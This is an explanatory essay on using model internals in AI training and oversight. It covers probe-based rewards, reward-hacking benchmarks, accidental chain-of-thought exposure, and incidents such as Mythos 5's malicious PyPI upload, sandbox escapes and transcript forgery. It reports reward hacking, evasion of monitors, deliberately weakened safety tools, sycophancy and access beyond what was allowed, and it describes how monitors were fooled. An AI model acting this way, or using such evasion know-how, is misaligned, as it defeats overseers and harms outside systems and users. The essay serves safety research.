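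The reward is the probe's grade multiplied by a score for legibility and a score for staying on topic. The original Gemma assigns both scores from the text alone. Because the three are multiplied, gibberish that the probe happened to grade highly would still get a low reward.

After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of the reduction did not come from the change in Gemma's weights. Of every 100 original hallucinations, the trained model avoided 10 without help. Inserting corrections while the model was writing its answer prevented another 35 by making the later text more accurate. The corrections and withdrawals themselves removed 13 more, after subtracting any new errors. The system also generated 32 candidate responses for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to help choose one.

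The original model achieved a reduction of about 31 per cent with the same live monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, so more than half of the 58 per cent reduction did not require a probe in the reward. Goodfire's product page, *Large Language Models*, gives the 58 per cent figure without mentioning the live monitoring.

Cost was the main argument for using activations. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 with probes, excluding the Gemini labels used to train them. Prasad and colleagues conservatively estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000, or 90 times as much. A less expensive alternative would be to have Gemma grade its own corrections in writing, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers tested both methods for choosing among 256 candidates from the untrained model, and the probes' choices succeeded nearly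 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's grades. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about its corrections that was missing from its written grades.

To make the probes harder to fool, the researchers ran them during training on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read the text that the model in training had written. The model in training could affect the score only through that text, so it gained nothing by changing how it represented the same words internally. It could still gain by writing text that the probes scored incorrectly, so the researchers also needed evidence that its behaviour had improved.

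Gemini provided some of that evidence by checking the final answers. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so the drop in errors did not come from making fewer claims. In a blind comparison, Gemini chose the trained model's answers over the original's 50.9 per cent of the time, which suggests that general quality was unchanged. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so a consistent error in its judgements could have affected both training and evaluation. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce this risk.

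*Features as Rewards* then tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. Using the probes to choose among 32 candidates gave essentially the same success rate whether the activations came from the frozen copy or the trained model. This test covered one training run. In its summary of the paper, Goodfire calls the result encouraging but "only a first data point".

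The probes used to detect hallucinations also kept working on the trained model. Of the claims they flagged, 85 per cent were false, but they caught only 56 per cent of all the false claims.

Hallucination is also a relatively favourable test. Nothing in this reward encouraged Gemma to make false claims, so the probe's signal did not have to outweigh another incentive. Reward hacking is harder to suppress because the hack itself earns reward.

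### Penalties and screening against reward hacking

*Steering RL Training* reports a benchmark for this harder case, built on Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. The model had to solve programming problems, and the prompt named the function that would test its solution. A loophole allowed the model's code to replace that function with its own version, which could approve any answer. Before training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09 per cent of responses. In every unprotected run, the model found the loophole within about 100 steps, and after 200 steps the models exploited it 79 per cent of the time in testing.

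The researchers tried two responses when a monitor flagged an attempt. A penalty cancelled the reward for a correct solution, and screening removed the attempt from the update. They tested each response with several monitors. The ground-truth monitor ran the real tests, which a developer can't do for a loophole nobody knows about. The probe was a logistic regression on the original model's activations, and the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5 reading the code. They did three training runs for each combination.

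| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | About 0% hacking, better code than the baseline | 0.9% hacking, better code than the baseline |
| Probe | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Largely prevented hacking, but code got worse | Two of three runs learned to hack, and code got worse |

Models trained with a perfect monitor wrote better code than the baseline, a model trained on the same problems without the loophole. This surprised the researchers, who could not explain it.

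Accuracy alone does not explain why the probe did so well. Before training, it separated hacks from other answers almost perfectly, but during the penalty runs it classified only 80 per cent of attempts correctly. The researchers also deliberately made a ground-truth monitor wrong 10 per cent of the time. Although this monitor was more accurate than the probe, the model learned to hack in one of its three penalty runs. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect early signs of hacking. Another possible explanation is that accuracy counts false alarms and misses equally. A monitor that flags nearly every hack along with many legitimate attempts has low accuracy, but it still removes the incentive to hack. The Claude judge fits this pattern, as it was right only about half the time during training but caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of hacks.

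The failed penalty run shows how much a few misses can matter. An attempt earned 0.5 for correct formatting and another 3 for passing the tests. The penalty was also 3, so a detected hack earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer, and a missed hack earned 3.5. With one hack in ten missed, the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Hacking therefore still earned a higher reward than an honest wrong answer. If the monitor misses a share *m* of hacks, the penalty has to exceed 3/(1 − *m*) to remove this advantage, which is about 3.3 here. The researchers suggest a penalty of 4, which would lower the average to −0.1. But a larger penalty does more damage when the monitor mistakenly flags honest work.

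At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced coding ability by about 2 percentage points less than penalties did, but it gave weaker protection against hacking. Even with perfect labels, it did nothing about attempts that solved the problem and also replaced the test function. These attempts became more common during training, and some real hacking appeared alongside them. With poor labels, screening sometimes discarded so many attempts that the few hacks it missed dominated the update.

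Monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training in runs where the model learned to hack, and changed little in the other runs. This is consistent with the models learning to avoid detection, but the researchers had too few runs to establish it.

The probe clearly did better than this judge, which was a small model answering without any written reasoning. The researchers think a larger budget would produce a better judge. A simple text search might have been enough, because the test function had the same name throughout training and attempts to replace it were visible in the code. The researchers also tried a method with no monitor, in which they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable and dropped the instruction afterwards. The results varied widely, and the protection was modest at best.

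### The dispute over training on internals

Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". They argue that optimisation pressure on any interpretability method eventually degrades it, as described in the forum discussion *goodfire and training on interpretability*. In their view, when developers penalise the bad thoughts they detect, the model learns to have the same thoughts where the detector misses them. Earlier research cited in *Steering RL Training* has shown that models can be trained so that activation monitors miss what they were built to detect.

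The critics mainly worry that training on activations makes them less reliable as evidence. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still use written reasoning and activations as an independent check. If the developer trains on activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, it may only have become harder to see, and the training has compromised the best tool for telling the difference. One critic adds that developers tend to use any helpful method until somebody proves that it hides misconduct, and argues that they should have to show that it doesn't before they adopt it.

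Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends research on these methods without claiming that developers should use them on their most advanced models. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and was an adviser on the Qwen benchmark. He argues that some goals are easier to specify through internals than through behaviour, such as getting a model to act for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for activations, though experiments are needed to find out how much harm it does.

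Nanda also doubts that damaging one tool would mean losing all of them. If a simple probe stops working, a more complex probe or an activation oracle might still work. He points out that no one has yet shown that interpretability works as a final check on models, and says he does not trust any existing lie detector.

He thinks some versions are riskier than others. If developers train against a fixed probe, they can probably fit a new one to the finished model. If they keep refitting the probe and training against each new version, he expects the model's representations to become hard to probe at all. He is more optimistic when the model has a good alternative to the unwanted behaviour. If defeating the probe is the only way to do well on a task, training will strongly favour defeating it. If the intended behaviour does equally well, the probe only has to make that behaviour the easier option.

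The two sides also disagree about how soon this will matter. Nanda expects the engineering work to deter leading developers unless the gains are large. A commenter with experience with large training systems replies that the changes would take a few days at most.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in whether training on internal signals works. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, concedes that putting a probe directly into the loss makes the model learn to fool the probe. He wants methods that work with gradient descent instead of against it. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in pirate slang learns both the mathematics and the slang. SAE features can show which parts of the update belong to each, and the developer could keep only the mathematics. Deleting the slang part fails because the model learns the slang another way, but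 McGrath says better algorithms exist. A critic in the forum discussion objects that this would be safe only if developers could interpret every part of the update, because the training pressure moves into the parts they don't understand.

McGrath proposes training with one set of tools and testing with another, so that the tests still provide independent evidence. Training needs methods that use little compute, such as SAEs, but a developer tests a finished model far less often and can use slower methods, such as activation oracles. He acknowledges that the plan is hypothetical and works only to the extent that the two sets of tools fail in different ways. However, many current tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts.

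The Gemma experiment gives this plan limited support. The reward probes still worked after training, but the model had little to gain from fooling them. A stronger test would train a model against one probe on a task that rewards misconduct, then compare the model's real behaviour with the results of that probe, a newly fitted probe and a different kind of tool. If all three still tracked the behaviour, the critics' argument would be much weaker. The Qwen benchmark already has the loophole and the ground truth needed for this test.

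### Whether repairs apply the same pressure

Anthropic says it kept internal signals out of the reward for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, though it did repair some of the problems they revealed. These repairs still let the probes influence the model indirectly. Suppose that 100 training environments reward cheating and a probe flags 70 of them. After engineers repair those 70, the probe could flag nothing even though the other 30 still reward cheating that it misses.

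Closing a loophole puts much weaker pressure on the model than a penalty on probe scores does, because it removes the benefit for detected and undetected cheats alike. At every update, a penalty compares many attempts at the same task and favours those with lower probe scores. An engineer makes only a few decisions about each environment, after reading what the model did.

The pressure grows if a developer keeps scanning, repairing and retraining a model until the probes find nothing, because the developer is then selecting the model partly for its low scores. Rolling back training whenever probe scores rise could have the same effect. Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026, but the signs of reward hacking that it describes were in the model's written output.

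A monitor can act as a penalty even when it isn't part of the reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that ends a test and alerts a person when a model tries to break out of its sandbox. Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning, but modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Anthropic does not explain the modification. The incentive would arise if the model lost its reward when a task ended early, because an escape attempt that the classifier missed would then receive more reward than one it caught. The same would be true of a probe that stopped episodes during training.

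Developers can guard against this by reserving some detectors only for testing the finished model, and never using them to trigger a repair or a rollback. If the working probes detect less cheating but the reserved detectors do not, the repairs have probably removed only the cheating that the working probes could detect. Anthropic's descriptions of its two scans do not mention reserving any detectors this way.

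## How known training failures were discovered

Developers can unintentionally put training pressure on a model's reasoning. For example, Anthropic had decided not to train on Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning, but an error gave the reward code access to it.

### Reasoning that reached the grader

Anthropic disclosed the error in April 2026. It affected about 8 per cent of the model's reinforcement-learning episodes, all in three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had trained with the same error. In describing the error, Anthropic did not say who or what found it.

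*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that this was at least the second independent error of its kind. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) An earlier bug exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4 was also trained with its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

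In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. The errors in the next models were therefore failures to follow an existing policy. The exposure continued after Mythos Preview. According to commenters in the forum discussion of Redwood's post, it affected 7.8 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Opus 4.8.

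### Why training curves and probes can look normal

Suppose a model makes two attempts at an office task. Both produce the same spreadsheet and skip a required check, but the model admits this only in the reasoning of the first attempt. A grader that sees only the spreadsheet gives each attempt 0.8. Because the scores are equal, both advantages are zero and training favours neither attempt.

If a bug also shows the reasoning to the grader, the candid attempt's score falls to 0.4. The average is then 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the candid attempt gets an advantage of −1 and the silent one +1. Training makes the admission less likely, although the work is equally bad in both attempts. As the admissions disappear, the average reward rises from 0.6 towards 0.8, which looks like ordinary learning. This update need not cause a loss spike or an unusual gradient.

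A probe is also unlikely to find the bug, because the fault is in the program around the model, and activations don't record which text that program later passes to the grader. A probe for deception might react to the skipped check, but it would react the same way if the grader had never seen the reasoning. Engineers could look for a growing gap between what probes detect and what the model writes, or for a rise in grader awareness, but either could have other causes.

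The exposure matters only if the grader's score depends on the reasoning. One commenter on Redwood's post argued that the score would not depend on it in these areas, since a program can check the results of the tasks. Others replied that developers often use a language model as the grader, which would naturally give a lower score for a stated intention to cheat. In support of this reply, Anthropic reported that the exposed reasoning in some cases reached preference models, which score responses by how desirable they seem, and that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning.

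### Checks that could have found the bug

Redwood suggests someone should have read 100 random examples of the exact text sent to the grader. If 8 per cent of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 random episodes include none of these is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. Whoever read the examples would also need to know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault, and Redwood thinks not knowing this may have been part of the problem.

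Reading random episodes would probably have missed the earlier bug. With 0.01 per cent of episodes affected, a sample of 100 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 30,000. Redwood therefore also proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a stored episode, reruns the grader and checks whether the score changes. If a grader's scores vary between runs, the test must look for changes larger than the usual variation. A commenter adds that software teams routinely run such tests before deploying new code.

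Redwood estimates that noticing the bug in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check should have taken a couple of weeks. The estimate is rough, because Redwood describes its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic as speculation. But both checks are simple, and neither requires access to activations.

### How much the exposure mattered

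Anthropic considers it plausible that the error affected Mythos Preview's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of attempts with long reasoning. Earlier models succeeded in almost none, but they were also much less capable, so the error may not be responsible for the difference.

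Later models provide little evidence of a large effect. A commenter on Redwood's post, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that the reduced exposure in Opus 4.8 did not significantly change its stealth in SHADE-Arena or how easily monitors could read its reasoning. Opus 4.8 did have unusually little control over its written reasoning, as one would expect if exposure teaches such control. But Mythos 5 also had little exposure, and in AISI's tests it followed rules about its reasoning more than twice as often as Opus 4.8.

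Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models leave more out of their written reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he does not think these errors are the main cause. He points out that Claude models sometimes do part of their thinking in the answer, and graders are supposed to see the answer. Training on the answer could teach a habit that carries over to the reasoning. Anthropic also fine-tunes new models on transcripts from older ones, so the habit could pass from one model to the next.

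Redwood's main complaint is that a developer's safety assessments become less trustworthy if it cannot be sure that training follows its own plan. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on readable reasoning, and that the company probably takes more care over the parts of its safety plan that matter more to it. Anthropic similarly said that its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

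### Faults that appeared in use

Anthropic credits pilot use by its own staff with revealing how recklessly Mythos Preview could behave. It had checked the training environments beforehand and fixed many faults. It had also monitored training episodes and found reward hacking that loosely resembled the later behaviour, but it was unclear how this would carry over to real work. The most worrying behaviour then appeared in complex internal tasks, not in Anthropic's evaluations. SAE features later helped interpret some of these episodes, such as the search for credentials in a program's memory.

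In response to this discovery, Anthropic added training environments that tempt the model to give itself more access, destroy things while cleaning up, or go beyond its task. The model is penalised if it does any of these. In some environments, the misconduct has already happened, and the model has to admit it and avoid making things worse. The environments give no reward for completing the task, so the model has less to gain from misbehaving more secretly.

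Anthropic also describes a way to make such repairs without using the monitoring and audits that reveal the faults, so that these remain reliable evidence. Engineers build a separate small test that recreates the fault, try out fixes on it, and train the model on a third set of data.

OpenAI's best-known training failure was an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users had complained. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said that its offline tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

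The company blamed a combination of changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for weakening the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Persona vectors, which can score training data for sycophancy, appeared only later that year, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have helped. The testers had already given a warning, but the people in charge gave more weight to the favourable numbers. A clearer warning might have made a difference.

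### An alarm on network traffic

The most serious incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began with an ordinary test of finished models, in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

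The agents' misconduct ran from 25 to 28 July 2026. On the last morning, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then searched all 122 runs with automated scans and manual review, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

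General security monitoring detected the behaviour, rather than a system built to watch the agents, and model internals played no part. AISI says monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It has since begun to add such monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

The later investigation also relied heavily on behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was doing. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that evaluators should treat misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing is real.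 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day, reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

### Break-ins found in stored transcripts

Anthropic found similar incidents in its own testing, but more slowly. It had told Claude models in cybersecurity tests that they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company searched about 141,000 stored transcripts, found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems, and reported them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth case, from January.

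Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Discovery was also slow at OpenAI, according to a *Washington Post* report listed in the AI Incident Database. Staff there took weeks to notice what a group of the company's models had done during a cybersecurity test in the spring of 2026.

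In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model kept writing that the internet it saw was simulated, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. Anthropic later said it should not have based such strong claims about the model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

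Behavioural tests provided most of the evidence against the explanation. Anthropic showed each tool output on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mentioned that possibility more often, but its actions did not change significantly. It abandoned the upload to the real PyPI only when told outright that its target was live on the public internet.

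Anthropic then used the template lens and an NLA to compare the model's statements with its activations. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. While the model described the environment as simulated, the lens detected words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. Of 234 actions in which the model called the environment simulated, 44 had NLA explanations suggesting that it was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt.

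Anthropic considers these results, on their own, only weak evidence that the model had unwritten doubts. An NLA's output might describe a payment page as real because the page looked real, even if the model had formed no belief about it. Anthropic also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, but the NLA's output may only have described an argument the model was openly making. The researchers say they trust written reasoning and follow-up answers most because they have more experience interpreting them.

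The PyPI incident is still a reason to look for signals that do not depend on the model's account of itself. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read chains of thought, they caught the other two incidents it studied in depth but would have missed this one, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic does not report testing an activation-based monitor on the same transcripts, which would directly test whether internals could reveal what these monitors missed. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably, and proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the break-ins.

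In June, before AISI's incident, Anthropic reported interpretability evidence that Mythos 5 recognised its reckless actions as transgressive. But Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misconduct as severe as the PyPI attack, and a later search through the model's training did not identify a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement-learning transcripts but did not become more common during training. In a separate test, adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced this biased reasoning.

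### What undetected reward hacking can lead to

Reward hacking may do damage beyond the lost training signal. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those cheats worked. The Decoder reports that the model's misconduct spread beyond cheating. When researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection.

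Further training on human feedback only partly solved the problem. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming, so a developer who tested it mainly by chatting could have concluded the training had worked. The researchers had deliberately given the model knowledge of the cheats, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a result. Anthropic says small changes to its normal training have not readily produced subtle or coherent misalignment, but adds that Mythos Preview is much more capable than the models in that research.

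OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. Reward might be the model's final goal, or a means of protecting another goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Either motive could produce the same high scores in training.

One remedy from the 2025 research was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, as in the Qwen benchmark. Anthropic uses this as a backup for Mythos Preview, but it can interfere with monitoring. In the test where Anthropic's training monitor caught about 90 per cent of realistic hacks, it missed one because an inoculation prompt had described the hack as permissible. The monitor also didn't reliably detect a wrong answer stated confidently enough to convince the grader, or some cases where the model did only the part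 of a task that counted towards its score.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks to make them harder to catch. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every hack often enough to raise a severe alarm. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent of the hacks fell below that threshold. Models don't normally get this much help in training, because Anthropic keeps the monitor's verdicts out of the reward.

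### A biased sample of failures

| Failure | What detected it | Stage | Role of internals | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning exposed to the grader at Anthropic | Not stated | After several models had trained with the error | None reported | Disclosure; much less exposure by Opus 4.8 |
| Reckless actions by Mythos Preview | Use by staff | Internal use of early versions | Helped interpret episodes afterwards | New training environments |
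| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Users | After release | None reported | Withdrawal of the update |
| Mythos 5's attack on a software project | Network security monitoring | AISI's test of a finished model | None in detection | End of all runs; tighter internet controls |
| Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Searches of stored transcripts | Weeks or months after some of the tests | Weak evidence about the models' beliefs | New tests, monitors and rules for test partners |

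None of these discoveries began with a signal from activations. With Opus 4.6's language switching, too, the odd replies came first and the internal evidence later helped explain them. These cases do not show that internals rarely find faults, because a problem that a probe catches early in training may be fixed quickly and never become a public failure. Anthropic says it fixed numerous faulty environments before training Mythos Preview, but it does not describe each one.

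The sample is also biased towards failures that outsiders could see. When a model has flattered millions of users or attacked someone else's software, people outside the company are likely to have noticed first, and the developer has little choice but to explain it. Companies that disclose more also seem to fail more, which partly explains why Anthropic appears so often in the table. The table also leaves out failures that nobody has found, including any that could be detected only by examining model internals.

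## What practitioners use the tools for, and who acts on the findings

Public failures are a poor guide to everyday use, because engineers may fix many faults that nobody outside the company hears about. Practitioners' own accounts fill part of this gap, and suggest that engineers have mostly used these tools to make models work better, and that safety became a much stronger reason to invest in them during 2026.

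### Tools for the people who build the model

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. They found that most explanation tools in use served machine-learning engineers debugging models rather than the people affected by the models' decisions.

In the same year, Kaur and colleagues studied how well data scientists understood such tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), they closely observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. Participants often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. AuditBench's automated investigator later showed a similar weakness.

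Both 2020 studies predate today's large language models. They mostly concerned tools that rate how much each input contributed to a prediction, so they are only indirect evidence about probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The gap between debugging and accountability remains, however. An engineer who discovers that a model relies on an accidental pattern can fix it, but accountability requires that someone who did not build the model learn of the fault, and the engineer may have no duty to report it.

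### What Goodfire sells

Goodfire, which ran several of the experiments described earlier, introduced a commercial platform called Silico in April 2026. The company describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an agent that plans and runs experiments on them. Silico has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

| Advertised use of Silico | What it involves | Main purpose |
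|---|---|---|
| Health checks | Finding undertraining, information bottlenecks and feature collapse | Performance |
| Learning from less data | Changing the data, objective or architecture | Performance |
| Stronger predictions | Using internals to improve sampling and search | Performance |
| Checking what a prediction rests on | Separating real understanding from accidental correlations | Both |
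| Debugging failures | Finding causes before the model is in use | Both |

These are the seller's own claims, and Goodfire gives no figures for them on Silico's product page.

Feature collapse shows why a health check is mainly about performance. Suppose a robot's model should represent a box as (3, 1) and a person as (1, 3). If training makes it represent both as (2, 2), later layers that rely on this vector can't distinguish them. The robot will perform badly, and ordinary tests will probably reveal the problem. The fault is dangerous if the robot works near people, but it doesn't involve concealment by the model.

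Goodfire's work on using probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations also had both a safety purpose and a commercial one, because false claims can harm users, and customers will pay for a model that makes fewer of them.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clearer safety use. It reports that a distinct internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can use this signal to detect cheating in real time, efficiently enough to run at scale. This is again a vendor's claim, but reward hacking can make a model look better on its training curves, so a customer who wanted only a higher score would have less reason to buy the detection method.

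### Google DeepMind's turn to simpler methods

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues described the change that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now chooses problems that seem important for safety and suited to its skills, and it will use a method that doesn't involve model internals if that method works better.

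SAEs were a large part of the reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, and at first judged them by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features. The scores improved, but the researchers could not tell how useful the improvement was. They could measure, for example, that one SAE lost 20 per cent of the information in an activation and another lost 15, but not whether an engineer could use either to find a deceptive model.

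They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also performed poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model).

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda says SAEs are still good at suggesting explanations that researchers did not expect. Linear probes and steering vectors do better, he says, when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The cases above fit this pattern. Goodfire's SAE-based method found the fan fiction about dead fish, which nobody had thought to look for, while Anthropic used probes when it scanned Claude Mythos 5's training for chosen areas of concern.

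Nanda's favourite example of a simple method comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on existing tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model then showed misalignment roughly 8 per cent of the time. Nanda thinks this subtraction worked on a problem for which the field's ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless.

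The 8 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the subtraction removed only part of the evaluation awareness and steering can disturb a model in other ways, as some of the control vectors in the Mythos 5 experiment did. But the result gave Anthropic good reason not to trust the original figure of zero.

The DeepMind team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that researchers can't yet test. For example, someone who wants to stop future models from recognising tests might first measure how well a method stops a current model from recognising them. Nanda lets researchers explore for about two weeks before they have to look for a proxy task. His team has explored Gemini 3's reinforcement-learning transcripts in this way and found a lot of odd behaviour, although he gives no examples. Reading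 those transcripts doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Some researchers think this pragmatic approach is too narrow. One commenter on the announcement argued that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton could not have predicted the practical uses of mechanics. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog essay, argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric, and that the pragmatic approach confuses the two. The DeepMind team concedes that more ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment.

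Proxy tasks are a good way to choose a tool for debugging a current model, since an engineer can see whether the tool beats a simpler one. They are weaker evidence about future models because they test only faults that researchers already know how to create, and the most dangerous faults may be of a kind nobody has thought of.

### Anthropic's new priorities

A year after the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It plans to concentrate on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think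 and generalise.

One reason is that the text models write is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. He concludes that it is becoming more urgent for developers to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

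Another reason is the demand for investigations after incidents such as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted, or what in its context influenced the decision, and Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. But the answers so far have been modest. Anthropic's study of the PyPI incident, for example, relied mainly on behavioural tests.

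The two teams disagree more about what will soon be necessary than about SAEs. DeepMind's researchers are willing to drop internals wherever a simpler method works. Anthropic expects the simplest method, reading the text, to become less effective, which makes internals worth developing even where they don't yet outperform simpler methods. Lindsey includes evaluation, which is encouraging because Anthropic's accounts of its training scans gave no figures for false alarms and misses.

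Developers of open models have shown more interest in debugging and data. Ai2 promotes Goodfire's work on its post-training data partly because Goodfire could test fixes without losing broader capability gains. The K2 Team released detailed records of gradients and loss spikes, but found reward hacking by having another model read transcripts.

### A break-in that nobody studied from the inside

OpenAI became more interested in model internals after July 2026, when hundreds of its AI agents escaped from their sandboxes during a cybersecurity benchmark and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire, the agents were looking for ways to get away with cheating on the test.

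The independent evaluator METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". OpenAI's 51-page report did not use them either.

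The transcripts were an unreliable source because the agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete them. METR found only small forgeries that succeeded, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, but could not rule out better ones it had missed. Investigators can normally recover activations by running a transcript through the model again, but METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

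Even access to the model might not have solved the problem, because if an agent has replaced a sentence in its transcript, rerunning the transcript produces activations for the replacement, not the original. To capture the original, a developer would have to run probes while the agents are working and store the scores where the agents can't reach them. A probe score is a single number per token, so storing the scores would take little space.

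Henry sees the incident as an argument for reading internals, though he accepts that the tools are still at an early stage. But OpenAI says that a simpler safeguard, its current chain-of-thought monitor, was not running at the time and would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If OpenAI's after-the-fact judgement is right, reading the agents' text would have been enough to alert the team.

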